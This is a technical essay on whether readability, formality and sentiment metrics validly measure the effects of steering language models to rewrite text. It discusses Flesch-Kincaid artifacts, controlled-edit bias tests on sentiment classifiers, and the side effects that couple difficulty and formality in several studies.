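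This is possible because a formula can predict difficulty without measuring its cause. People who write for inexperienced readers use short sentences and familiar words, but they also choose simpler ideas, give examples and put things in a helpful order. These features tend to occur together in existing texts, so a count of one indicates the others. If an editor changes only the sentence length, it no longer indicates the other features.

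An invented example makes the problem explicit. Suppose that comprehension depends only on how hard the ideas are, on a scale *D* from 0 to 5:

percentage of correct answers = 90 − 10*D*

Suppose also that writers use longer sentences for harder ideas, with an average length of *L* = 10 + 4*D* words. A researcher who measures sentence length and comprehension in existing texts will find that

percentage of correct answers = 115 − 2.5*L*

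This formula fits every existing text perfectly. A text with *D* = 4 has 26 words per sentence, and its readers answer 50% of the questions correctly. If an editor splits its sentences until they average 10 words, the formula predicts 90%, but readers still get 50% because the ideas are as hard as before.

Real texts are less extreme, since long sentences and rare words probably cause some difficulty themselves. But splitting sentences can also offset the benefit, for example by removing a "because" that told the reader how two facts were related. Experiments on a revision method that Bruce Britton and Sami Gülgöz published in 1991 are consistent with this. Writers used the method to add missing connections to texts, and readers learned more from the revised texts, especially if they knew little about the subject.

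Whether the grade is a valid measure for a steered model therefore depends partly on how the model edits. If the model chooses familiar words, explains terms and adds examples, a lower grade may go with a real improvement, much as it does in existing texts. There is much less reason to expect a benefit if the model mainly splits sentences. An evaluator can partly distinguish these cases by calculating how much of the change in grade comes from each part of the formula. In the Navy passages with both kinds of simplification, shorter sentences accounted for about 4.3 grades of the 6.0-grade reduction, and those edits did not help the recruits.

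## Controlled edits that change a score but not the attribute

In a controlled edit, a researcher changes one feature of a text that should not affect the attribute, keeps the rest the same, and scores both versions. For example, "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" should get the same sentiment score, so any difference is an error. Nobody has to rate the sentences, because the researcher knows in advance that the correct difference is zero. The Navy experiments, by contrast, needed more than a thousand recruits to show that shorter sentences lowered the grade without helping readers.

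The opposite test changes the attribute and keeps everything else the same. *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) reverses the sentiment of political posts while preserving their topic, informal style and political context, so a classifier's label should reverse too. A scorer needs to pass both tests, because one that returned 0.5 for every text would correctly ignore irrelevant edits but also miss changes in the attribute.

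It is hard to change only one thing in a text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence in each question changed 14.1% of the answers, so the result of the gender swap alone is not enough to show gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

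These models were answering questions, not scoring texts, but a classifier or LLM judge could be unstable in the same way. Averaging over several paraphrases reduces random instability but does not remove a consistent preference for one group.

### Full stops and the Flesch-Kincaid grade

Suppose every sentence in a text has 20 words, and an editor splits each one in half with a full stop. The average sentence length falls from 20 to 10 words, so the Flesch-Kincaid grade falls by 0.39 × 10 = 3.9, although no word has changed. This drop is about 39% of the difficulty axis used by Chang and colleagues, which spans 10.1 grades.

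Replacing every second full stop in the split text with a semicolon reverses the edit and raises the grade by the same 3.9. If a user asked for the text to be 0.4 harder, a model could achieve a miscalibration of only 0.03 by changing five punctuation marks.

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested such edits on the output of five text simplification systems that had rewritten sentences from news articles. They applied six mechanical edits to between 10% and 100% of the sentences, choosing the positions at random, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The table shows the grades of three systems when the edit was applied to every sentence. In text simplification, a lower grade counts as better.

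| Edit to every sentence | Dress-Ls | EncDecA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Insert "the" at random | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

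Dress-Ls started with a worse grade than Hybrid. Adding random full stops to 10% of its sentences lowered its grade to 4.5, the best of the systems. Two other common measures barely changed. BLEU, which here counts word sequences shared with a human simplification, fell from 0.237 to 0.233, and SARI, which also takes the original sentence into account, stayed at 0.363.

Inserting "the" into up to 60% of the sentences gradually lowered the grade of Dress-Ls from 5.02 to 4.89, but at 70% the grade jumped to 5.26. The jump is close to 0.39, the amount that one extra word per sentence adds to the grade. Dress-Ls averaged 14.39 words per sentence, so the insertions raised the average to 14.99 at 60% and 15.09 at 70%. The program that computed the grades evidently dropped the fraction, using 14 at 60% and 15 at 70%.

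The program also appears to have counted each inserted full stop as a word without syllables, since halving sentences of 14.39 words should lower the grade by 2.8, but the reported drop was 3.6. Dress-Ls still overtakes Hybrid when the grades are recalculated without either quirk, so the main finding holds. But the quirks made the largest effects look larger than the formula alone would.

Systems that habitually shorten sentences are a more realistic worry than random full stops, which no developer would deliberately release because they make text harder to read. Tanprasert and Kauchak therefore recommend reporting average sentence length and syllables per word instead of the grade. Hybrid, for example, reduced average sentence length from 23.1 words to 12.4, which accounts for 4.2 grades of the 4.4-grade drop in its score. It split no sentences, so it must have shortened them by deleting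 words. The grade alone cannot distinguish deleted information from simpler writing.

### Software, headings and lists

The formula does not define a word, a sentence or a syllable, so each programmer must decide what counts as one. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) compares five free Python packages on 70 passages with known counts or scores. Some packages split text into words at every space, and others follow more detailed rules, such as rules for punctuation. The packages count syllables using hyphenation rules, vowels or a dictionary. One package treats every line as a sentence, so a paragraph on one line counts as a single sentence. Another ignores very short sentences.

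Four of the five packages gave a median Flesch-Kincaid grade about 5% too low. One of these was a 2021-era version of textstat, the package that Chang and colleagues also use. Most pairs of packages ranked 1,500 privacy policies in substantially different orders of difficulty. A uniform 5% error would not change the order, so the errors must depend on the text.

Adding headings can raise or lower a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade, depending on how the program counts sentences. Suppose a text of 100 words in five sentences gains five one-word headings. A program that counts each heading as a sentence finds an average of 10.5 words per sentence instead of 20, which lowers the grade by 3.7. A program that joins each heading to the next sentence finds an average of 21, which raises the grade by 0.4. Both figures exclude any effect of syllables.

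Bulleted lists can have an even larger effect. If a model turns the same five sentences into five bullet points without full stops, a program that relies on punctuation may count them as one sentence of 100 words, which raises the grade by 31.2. A program that counts each bullet point as a sentence gives the same grade as before.

Researchers who score health information handle this in different ways:

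- The Sydney Health Literacy Lab's editor counts a bullet point as a sentence even without a full stop, but by default leaves out bullet points and headings of fewer than four words, as *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information* explains.
- *Description of Cardiological Apps From the German App Store* replaces bullet characters with full stops where the previous item lacks suitable punctuation, to avoid a "grossly incorrect" score.
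- *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* removes bullet characters from chatbot answers but keeps the headings.

Leaving lists out of the analysis can change whether a document meets a plain-language target. In *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials*, Washington State's manual meets the target only if the analysis includes its lists. Lists may well help food workers, since they break a procedure into steps, but the change in readability grade doesn't measure how much they help.

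Scoring every model with the same program is a common defence against such problems, but it works only if the models format their answers in similar ways. If one chatbot writes five sentences and another writes the same words as five unpunctuated bullet points, the same calculator could put them 31 grades apart. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* relies on this defence and keeps bullet formatting in the chatbot answers it scores. It treats the absolute grades as dependent on the calculator, but argues that identical processing supports valid comparisons between models.

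Missing punctuation creates a similar problem in source texts. Chang and colleagues noticed that Reddit posts often lack it, so they ended every paragraph with a full stop, but this does not fix long unpunctuated stretches within a paragraph. A post with 40 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word has a grade of 15.4, which the difficulty axis clips to 1. If a model only adds enough full stops to halve the sentences, the grade falls to 7.6, or 0.47 on the axis. This change of 0.53 falls in the bin for "much" easier. Readers would probably welcome the punctuation, but few would call the text much easier.

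### Names and groups in sentiment scores

The best-known controlled edits for sentiment were tested on an older generation of systems. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 entries from a competition to predict the sentiment and emotions in tweets. They wrote 11 sentence templates, such as "The conversation with ⟨person⟩ was ⟨emotion word⟩", and filled them with gendered phrases and with first names common among African Americans or European Americans. This produced 8,640 sentences, which each system scored from 0 to 1.

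Of the 36 systems that predicted sentiment, 31 consistently scored one gender higher, usually women. On race, 29 consistently gave more positive scores to sentences with European American names, four favoured African American names, and three showed no consistent difference. The average differences were small, at most 0.03 for gender or race among the systems with a consistent bias, but the largest difference for a single pair of sentences in any system was 0.34.

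A small difference in the same direction across many pairs is good evidence of bias, because random instability would produce differences in both directions. The maximum of 0.34 is weaker evidence, since an unstable system's score might change just as much after a harmless paraphrase.

The systems without a consistent bias were not necessarily more dependable. On the four emotion tasks, the systems with no consistent gender difference had the largest differences between individual sentences, about 0.04 in each direction, compared with roughly 0.01 to 0.025 for the others. Their errors cancelled on average but would still affect an evaluator's comparison of two versions of a sentence.

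Gendered words also tended to have a larger effect in sentences without emotion words, such as "I saw ⟨person⟩ in the market". Among the sentiment systems that favoured women, the average difference on pairs where the female version scored higher was 0.023 across all sentences and 0.039 across the neutral ones. The comparison is loose because the set of systems with a significant bias differed between the two averages. Sentiment scores still call for care when a model rewrites neutral prose, because a name may be one of the few words a scorer associates with any sentiment.

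Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, extended the method to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They used product reviews rated from 1 to 5 to train two kinds of classifier, a simple one based on word counts and a version of BERT. Both kinds were biased in all four languages, though not always against the minority group or women. The BERT classifiers were less biased overall.

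The errors also differed in size. The German word-counting classifier's rating often moved from "very positive" to "very negative" when a sentence mentioned a minority group. The BERT classifier made many smaller shifts, such as from neutral to negative. Smaller errors are an improvement, but they are harder to notice and closer in size to the changes an evaluator might expect from steering.

Some of these pairs changed more than group membership. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared "the Turk" with "him" to avoid the unnatural phrase "the German person". This comparison also replaces a pronoun with a noun and makes the sentence more specific. First names have a related problem, since they can suggest age and social class as well as race. A matched paraphrase would help show how much of the score difference comes from the group.

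Both studies predate the classifiers and language models that most evaluators use now. Later work has made the test sentences more realistic. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) replaces people's names in existing texts with common names from different countries, then measures how the labels and probabilities from ready-made tweet classifiers change. *BTC-SAM* (2025) has a language model write varied sentences about social groups and then produce a matching version of each about another group. This covers many more situations than 11 templates, but a model that rewrites a whole sentence can more easily change something besides the group.

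Newer tests are not always sensitive enough to check an axis. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes 21 demographic edits to each of 100 texts and compares the sentiment labels that three small language models assign before and after, treating "mixed" and "neutral" as the same label. Comparing labels is reasonable for a system that outputs labels, but it misses changes that leave the label the same, such as a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, which would be a change of 0.10 on a sentiment axis.

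How much a score should change is less obvious when an edit replaces the topic than when it replaces a name. Replacing "a new hospital" with "a new prison" in a minister's announcement should not change a measure of the minister's tone, but it probably should change a measure of how good the news is. Negation is simpler because it changes the sentiment whether that means tone or how good the news is. Mohammad gives "may be good", "was good" and "was not good" as phrases that a system should interpret differently, so a scorer that gives all three the same value is wrong.

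### Grammar, dialect and tagging errors in formality scores

An evaluator can directly calculate how an edit changes the Heylighen-Dewaele index. For example, the earlier text with an index of 61 could have 100 words, of which 53 count as formal and 31 as informal.

Many people whose first language has no articles leave some out in English. If the writer had omitted five articles, which count as formal, the text would have 95 words and an index of 58.9. A model that only restored the missing articles would raise the index by 2.1 points, or 0.07 on the formality axis, without changing how much the text depends on its context.

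Dialect can have the opposite effect. Speakers of African American English can omit "is" in sentences such as "She working late". Removing three such verbs from the original 100 words raises the index from 61 to 62.9, because it counts verbs as informal. A model that converted the passage into standard English would therefore appear to make it less formal. Many readers would expect it to become more formal, and Heylighen and Dewaele's theory gives no reason to expect a change either way.

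Tagging errors have a larger effect per word. If a part-of-speech tagger mistakes a noun for a verb in a 100-word text, the index falls by one point. In a 50-word text, the shortest that Chang and colleagues accept, it falls by two. Three such errors in a text that short would lower the index by six points, or 0.21 on the axis, more than the largest change they describe as "slightly".

They tag parts of speech with the small English model of spaCy, a free language-processing library. The model has no separate class for articles, so they count "a", "an" and "the" themselves. It also groups "ago" with prepositions, which makes "three weeks ago" look more formal, although its meaning depends on when somebody says it. They expect this mismatch to have little effect because such words are rare. Misspelled words and missing capitals are more likely to cause errors, since informal source texts contain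 many of them and a model's output usually contains few.

### Which errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison

An error in a scorer does not always distort the measured effect of a model. The relationship is

measured change = actual change + (error in output − error in source)

A scoring error cancels out of the difference between two versions of a text if it is the same in both. Suppose a sentiment scorer takes 0.03 off any text that contains the name Ebony, and a model rewrites a complaint about a waiter called Ebony to make it more positive. The error cancels if the rewrite keeps the name, but not if it replaces the name with "the waiter". Similarly, when a tagger mistakes three misspelled nouns for verbs in a 100-word forum post, the error cancels if the model keeps the misspellings, but not if it corrects them.

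| Error | Actual change | Measured change if the words stay | Measured change if the model replaces or corrects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name lowers the sentiment score by 0.03 | 0.30 to 0.50 (+0.20) | 0.27 to 0.47 (+0.20) | 0.27 to 0.50 (+0.23) |
| Three tagging errors lower the formality index by 3 | 55 to 57 (+2) | 52 to 54 (+2) | 52 to 57 (+5) |

An error of 0.03 is minor when the actual change is 0.20. But if the model had replaced the name without changing the sentiment, the whole measured change would be error. The spelling corrections more than double the measured change in formality.

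Errors that are a fixed percentage of the score also leave goal-space coordinates unchanged, provided the evaluator uses the same program throughout. If a program makes every grade 5% too low, it also makes the range of the corpus 5% narrower, so rescaling cancels the error.

Keeping the words that cause an error is not always enough, though, because the size of the error can depend on the rest of the text. In the earlier example, a model splits five 20-word sentences in half, which should lower the grade by 3.9. Suppose both versions also have five one-word headings, which the scoring program counts as sentences. The average sentence length then falls from 105 ÷ 10 = 10.5 words to 105 ÷ 15 = 7 words, so the grade falls by only 1.4, almost two thirds less than it would without the headings.

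VADER's squashing step creates a similar problem. If words about a disaster contribute −6 to the total in both versions of a text, adding the word "great" raises the score by only 0.24, compared with 0.62 in a text with a total of 0. The topic's contribution cancels when one version's total is subtracted from the other's, but not when the final scores are subtracted. A trained classifier has the same problem if a name shifts its log-odds by a constant amount. If the name adds 2 to the log-odds and a rewrite adds another 2, the rewrite raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, whereas without the name it would raise it from 0.50 to 0.88.

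A trained scorer may also respond differently to the same word depending on whom the text describes. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined a toxicity classifier whose developers had already trained it to reduce bias. In sentences such as "They are terrible", negative words raised some of its toxicity scores, while neutral and positive words did not. When the sentence named a social group instead of "they", some scores also responded to neutral words and in some cases to positive ones. The result shows that an error linked to a group can vary with the other words in the sentence, but it does not show how often sentiment classifiers behave this way.

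Errors also fail to cancel when comparing groups instead of two versions of one text. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) describes a method that fills templates with different genders or nationalities, has a language model respond, and scores the responses with a BERT sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Suppose the language model writes the same sentence about a Norwegian and a Nigerian, and the classifier scores the two versions 0.60 and 0.57. The method would attribute the 0.03 difference to the language model, although the classifier caused all of it.

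Testing more texts reduces only errors that vary in direction. A model that always corrects spelling or uses bullet points will produce a similar error in each text, so the average will still be wrong. An evaluator can look for such errors by making the same controlled edits to the source and the output, then rescoring both. For example, the evaluator could replace every person's name with the same placeholder before rescoring sentiment, or remove headings and end each bullet point with a full stop before rescoring readability.

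If editing names or formatting hardly affects the measured change, they probably did not cause it. Paraphrases provide a further check. If ordinary paraphrases of a source text, with about as many words changed as in the model's output, shift its formality index by 3 points, then a 3-point shift in the output is little evidence that the model made the text more formal.

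## Side effects in steered models: caused by the model or by the scorers

When a language model rewrites a whole page and two scores rise together, the cause is less clear than in a controlled edit: it could be the model's habits, the way the scorers work, or English itself. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, the workshop forerunner of the study by Chang and colleagues, defines side effects as correlations between what the user requested and changes the user did not request, so a correlation counts whatever its cause. The full study attributes the correlations largely to the models.

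### Results of the four-axis test

Each of the 2,048 requests in the main test asked for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 on three of the four axes (difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length) and didn't mention the fourth. The prompt told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded awkward. Chang and colleagues sampled the source texts to cover goal-space as evenly as possible, so common styles wouldn't dominate the results.

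Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing a random level on every axis. Returning the source text unchanged gives an error equal to the size of the request, which is 0.69 for three changes of 0.4 each. The model therefore made progress towards the goals but stopped well short of them. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. All the models in the study are old by current standards, so these figures are more useful for judging the method than today's models.

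Larger models were better at making changes of the right size. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality improved much less. The best median of any model was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91. The 0.718 figure also depends on the range of each axis in the corpus.

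Some of this orthogonality comes from the requested axes, because a model that makes only some of the requested changes also moves off the requested direction. The overall median therefore can't show how much the models changed attributes that nobody mentioned.

A plot of individual movements is more direct evidence. For requests that mentioned difficulty but not formality, the researchers drew an arrow from each source text to the rewrite by Llama 3.3 70B. The arrows tend to run from easy and informal towards hard and formal. Each request left out only one axis, so these requests also asked for changes in vocabulary diversity and length. Because the researchers chose those changes at random, the changes are unlikely to explain why formality rose along with difficulty. But they could have raised formality in general, for example if the model used more bookish words whenever it had to vary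 its vocabulary.

Llama 3.3 70B also did worse when a request went against the usual correlation between difficulty and formality. Its median steering error was 0.535 when the two had to move in opposite directions and 0.404 when they had to move in the same direction. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern. This result doesn't identify the cause. A model that habitually writes difficult text formally would do worse on opposite-direction requests, but so would any writer if most edits that raise one score also raise the other.

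### Edits that raise both scores

Chang and colleagues argue that harder text need not be more formal under their formulas. The following rewrites of one sentence confirm this and show why difficulty and formality scores so often rise together. All four versions have eight words, so only the number of syllables affects the grade.

| Version | Syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Heylighen-Dewaele index |
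|---|---|---|---|
| He left because they refused to help him. | 10 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| The refusal of assistance led to his departure. | 14 | 8.2 | 75 |
| He departed because they refused to assist him. | 13 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| Tom left because Ann refused to help Tom. | 10 | 2.3 | 50 |

The second version turns verbs into nouns, which in English usually means adding an ending such as "-al", "-ance" or "-tion". These endings add syllables, and the new nouns need articles and prepositions, which also count as formal. Most pronouns have one syllable, so replacing them with nouns often lengthens the average word too. Using more nouns therefore raises both scores.

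In a longer text, the same edit affects formality much more than difficulty. Suppose the original sentence is part of a 100-word text and a model changes nothing else. The four extra syllables raise the grade by 0.47, or 0.05 on the difficulty axis. The formality index rises by 5 points, or 0.17 on the formality axis. If the user had asked only for a harder text, the orthogonality would be 0.97, even though the edit made the text harder.

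In the last two versions, the longer verbs "departed" and "assist" raise only the grade, while the names raise only the index. But many readers would also find those verbs more formal. An evaluator who used the index would report no side effect for the version with the longer verbs, so the choice of scorer can hide a side effect as well as create one. The version with names reads awkwardly and is possible only if the writer knows who the people are.

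One of the study's examples shows this tendency to use more nouns. Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. It made the post more formal, raising the formality index from 41.2 to 64.0, but the reading grade also rose, from 6.0 to 13.2. Pronouns fell from 20.9% of the words to 8.7%, and nouns rose from 8.8% to 22.0%. These two changes account for 12.7 of the 22.8 points added to the index. Sentence length barely changed, and nearly all of the rise in the grade came from longer words.

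In this case the side effect came from the model, not the formulas. The post began "well this happened last night", and the rewrite began "The aforementioned incident transpired last night", which almost any reader would find harder. An easier formal version was possible, since the same model produced one after further training, with a grade of 5.8 and an index of 53.7. The researchers chose this example because it showed the largest improvement after training, so it is not typical.

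### The appendix study of coupling

To find out whether the correlations came from the source texts or the model, Chang and colleagues ran what they call a small-scale investigation. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which had produced 128 rewrites for each request, and fitted a statistical model of the form

output score = effect of the source score + effect of the requested scores + adjustment for each source text + residual

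The residual is the part of the output score that the other terms do not predict. The researchers then compared the correlations between axes in the source texts with the correlations between the residuals. Several axes were positively correlated in the source texts, but many of these correlations changed sign in the residuals. The researchers conclude in the appendix that the model itself may contribute to the problem, and in the main text they say the result suggests that the entanglement is "LLM-induced".

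The changes of sign are good evidence that the model was not simply reproducing the correlations in its source texts. The analysis uses the same scorers throughout, however, so the changes provide little evidence about the formulas. Turning verbs into nouns tends to move both scores, which affects the residuals whether a model or a person makes the edit.

The analysis may also remove the effect it is meant to explain. Suppose the model adds 0.05 of formality for every 0.1 of extra difficulty that a user requests. If requested difficulty is one of the terms used to predict formality, as the equation suggests, the statistical model attributes this increase to the request. The residuals would then contain only the variation between different rewrites of the same request, not the average side effect. A change from a positive to a negative correlation would also not explain why difficulty and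 formality rose together in the plot.

Studies with other scorers give better evidence about whether the formulas cause the side effects. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models to write at five levels of an attribute, then had GPT-4.1 compare the outputs in pairs. When the models wrote arguments with formality as the only target, the correlation between requested and judged levels was 0.92 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. It fell to 0.41 when the request also specified a randomly chosen level of assertiveness. The correlation fell less for Gemma 3 12B, from 0.98 to 0.92, and for Qwen3 14B, from 0.99 to 0.94.

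The scoring did not use a syllable count or word-class formula, so models can have trouble controlling two attributes at once for reasons unrelated to such formulas. But the size of the drop varied greatly between models, and assertiveness is a different attribute from difficulty. The judge could also have confused the two attributes being controlled.

*APM* (2026), a study of style preferences, provides some evidence that other ratings can separate difficulty from formality. It applies factor analysis to attributes of language models' responses. "Simple language" and "sophisticated vocabulary" load strongly on one component with opposite signs, and "verbose" also loads strongly on it. "Formal" loads mainly on another component, with "dry" and "neutral" on the same side and "enthusiastic" and "colloquial" on the opposite side. This doesn't show that the attributes are independent, because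 formality could still have a smaller loading on the first component.

### Rewrites by people as a baseline

The most direct way to test whether the model or the scorers cause the side effect would be to give people the same source texts and requests, then score their rewrites with the same formulas. If formality rose as much in their rewrites as in the model's, the model would not be unusual. If their rewrites became harder to read with little change in formality, the model would be the more likely cause.

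The comparison would have to account for how much the human and the model each changed the text. A cautious human editor who raised difficulty by 0.1 and formality by 0.05 would have caused a smaller side effect than a model that raised them by 0.4 and 0.2, but in both cases formality would have risen half as much as difficulty. Evaluators should therefore compare the change in formality at equal changes in difficulty.

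Even if people and the model matched perfectly, writers might really make difficult prose more formal, or the formality index might rise for edits that no reader would call more formal. A second group of people could help distinguish these possibilities by comparing the formality of each source and its rewrite without seeing the scores.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest available comparison. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had revised their first drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

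The students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. When the models were asked for general improvements to the essay, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. GPT-5-mini also used 27% more nouns. All of these changes raise the Heylighen-Dewaele index, but the models also used fewer determiners, which include articles, and this would offset part of the rise. Pronouns fell by 31 to 56% even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

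The models also rewrote more of the text. On a measure of vocabulary change, where 0 means no change, the students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3 and Claude Haiku's averaged 0.476. Heavier editing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Haiku changed the vocabulary about twice as much as the students did but cut pronouns at least eight times as much as the students changed any word class. This is good evidence that the models had a bias towards nouns over pronouns that the students did not have.

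Other studies describe a similar preference. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) finds that ChatGPT often uses nouns, nouns formed from other words, and adjectives placed before nouns. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), language models' rewrites of personal stories contained longer words and fewer references to the writer. Longer words raise the readability grade, and fewer references to the writer raise the formality index.

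None of this is the needed test, because nobody asked the students to make their essays harder to read while keeping formality constant. Abdulhai and colleagues also report word classes instead of formality scores, and their writers were revising their own work, which may have made them more reluctant to remove "I" and "we".

The results suggest that an evaluator should measure what a model does when nobody requests a change of style. If a neutral paraphrase raises formality by 0.15 and a request for harder text raises it by 0.20, only 0.05 of the increase is due to the request. The other 0.15 is still an unwanted change for the user.

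This baseline has to match the type of text. In *Domain Regeneration* (2025), language models regenerated human texts, and the average Flesch-Kincaid grade rose for news and Wikipedia articles but fell for answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Human style also varies within a text, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares the first and second parts of human texts before interpreting how far a model's continuation departs from the original style.

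A simple first check could use GYAFC, a corpus of forum sentences that people rewrote more formally. Rao and Tetreault report that the average sentence grew only from 11.93 to 12.56 words, which adds about 0.25 to the Flesch-Kincaid grade. If syllables per word also rose only slightly, the rewriting made the sentences more formal without raising their grade much. An evaluator could compute formality and Flesch-Kincaid scores for the originals and the rewrites, pooling thousands of sentences because Flesch-Kincaid is unreliable for single ones. The result would apply only to modest changes, and to requests for formality rather than difficulty.

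### What the validity check can establish

Chang and colleagues chose formulas partly to keep measurement errors separate from steering failures, but formulas cannot do this if one kind of edit changes two scores at once. They present the formulas as an illustrative choice, not as authoritative measures. Their conclusion that side effects are pervasive therefore applies only to these four axes until someone repeats the test with others.

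In a check with Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the model's agreement with the formulas ranged from 67% for vocabulary diversity to 84% for length, and was 73% for both difficulty and formality. With about 2,000 pairs, these rates are too far above 50% to be due to chance, so the scores partly match what this model associates with words such as "formal".

Small LLM judges have agreed poorly with human ratings, and this check has other weaknesses. The model judged rewrites it had written itself. All four questions were in one prompt that didn't define any of the attributes, so the answer to one question could influence the others.

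A judge can agree with two correlated scores without distinguishing the attributes they measure. Suppose difficulty and formality scores move in the same direction in 80% of the rewrites, and a judge agrees with the difficulty score 73% of the time, then repeats its answer when asked about formality. If its errors are unrelated to whether the scores move together, it will agree with the formality score 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 64% of the time. A judge could therefore produce most of the agreement on formality without assessing it.

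A better check would report agreement separately for rewrites in which the two scores moved in opposite directions. A judge that gives the same answer to both questions must be wrong about one of them on every such pair, so high agreement on both would show that it can tell the attributes apart. People would be better judges than a small model, and a few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a large failure. Like the original check, it would test only the direction of each change, not its size.

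### Few side effects in steered summaries

Braun and colleagues (Findings of EACL 2026) reached a different conclusion. They steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers towards a topic, sentiment, readability level or toxic language. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 articles per setting.

For sentiment, readability and toxicity, they computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of short texts that differed mainly in the target attribute, such as a positive and a negative text on the same subject. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each text and averaged the differences between the paired texts. They then added a multiple of this average to the activations while the model wrote a summary. The multiple, called the steering strength, ranged from −5 to 5.

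At moderate strengths, steering one attribute generally left the average scores for the others unchanged, except that steering towards toxicity made the summaries' sentiment more negative. Steering towards negative sentiment did not make the summaries noticeably more toxic. At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, the text deteriorated and the scores became erratic.

The exception probably comes from the attributes themselves. Insults are nearly always negative, so a valid sentiment scorer should give a lower score to a summary full of them. A summary can be negative without insulting anyone, which explains why the effect runs in only one direction. Neither the model nor the scorer is at fault, but a user can't expect a summary to become much more toxic while remaining equally positive.

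The steering method probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Braun and colleagues also tried ordinary prompts, such as telling the model to use complex and sophisticated language, and again found few side effects apart from the one involving toxicity. Both studies also tested Llama 3.1 8B.

The choice of axes is a more plausible explanation. The summarization study had no scorer for formality, so it could not have detected the main side effect that Chang and colleagues found. One of its examples, which combined steering with prompting, suggests that the effect was present. In the complex version of a news summary, the United States is "precipitating a global economic calamity". In the simple version, which is clearly less formal, it is "close to causing a big economic problem" if politicians "don't fix the debt limit". *DLM-SWAI* (2026) also reports more formal phrasing in higher-level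 outputs after steering another kind of language model with texts written at several reading levels.

The studies also used different baselines. Braun and colleagues compared steered summaries with unsteered summaries from the same model, so any tendency that affected both equally cancelled out. Chang and colleagues compared the model's output with a source text, usually written by a person, so a general tendency towards nouns would count as a side effect.

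They also summarized the results differently. Suppose a model raises difficulty by 0.2 in every text, while formality rises by 0.2 in half of the texts and falls by 0.2 in the other half. The average change in formality is 0, so a plot of averages would show no side effect. Orthogonality is 0.71 for every text because it ignores the direction of the unwanted movement. Neither summary is wrong, but averages show only side effects that are consistent across texts, while orthogonality also counts inconsistent ones.

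The number of requested changes may also matter. The summarization study targeted one attribute at a time, while the main rewriting test requested three changes at once. In a simpler test by Chang and colleagues, with only difficulty and formality as axes and one requested change, Llama 3.1 8B had a mean orthogonality of just 0.147. However, the model returned 13% of the texts unchanged and made little progress towards the goals (mean miscalibration 0.986), so its low orthogonality is much weaker evidence that it avoids side effects.

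The trained scorers might also have missed small changes. Braun and colleagues compared them with GPT-5-mini, and for readability the two methods ranked texts in a fairly similar order but spaced them differently. When the steering strength went from 0 to −0.5, GPT-5-mini's average simplicity rating fell by 0.39 and the readability model's score fell by 1.1. From −0.5 to −1, the rating fell by another 0.24, but the score fell by only 0.2. With the same spacing, it would have fallen by about 0.7. A side effect in that part of the scale could therefore be much smaller when measured with one scorer than with the other.

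An evaluator could test several of these explanations by rescoring the existing steered and unsteered summaries with the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the Heylighen-Dewaele index, then calculating the average changes and the orthogonality for each pair. If formality rose whenever a summary became more complex, the missing axis would explain much of the disagreement. Otherwise, the task, the baseline and the number of requests would be more likely causes.

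## Scores used as targets for sampling, training and strong steering

In most of the evidence so far, the scores did not influence the texts they measured. They do when a developer generates many rewrites and keeps the one with the best score, or trains a model to produce text that scores well. A score that tracked an attribute in ordinary text can then stop tracking it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

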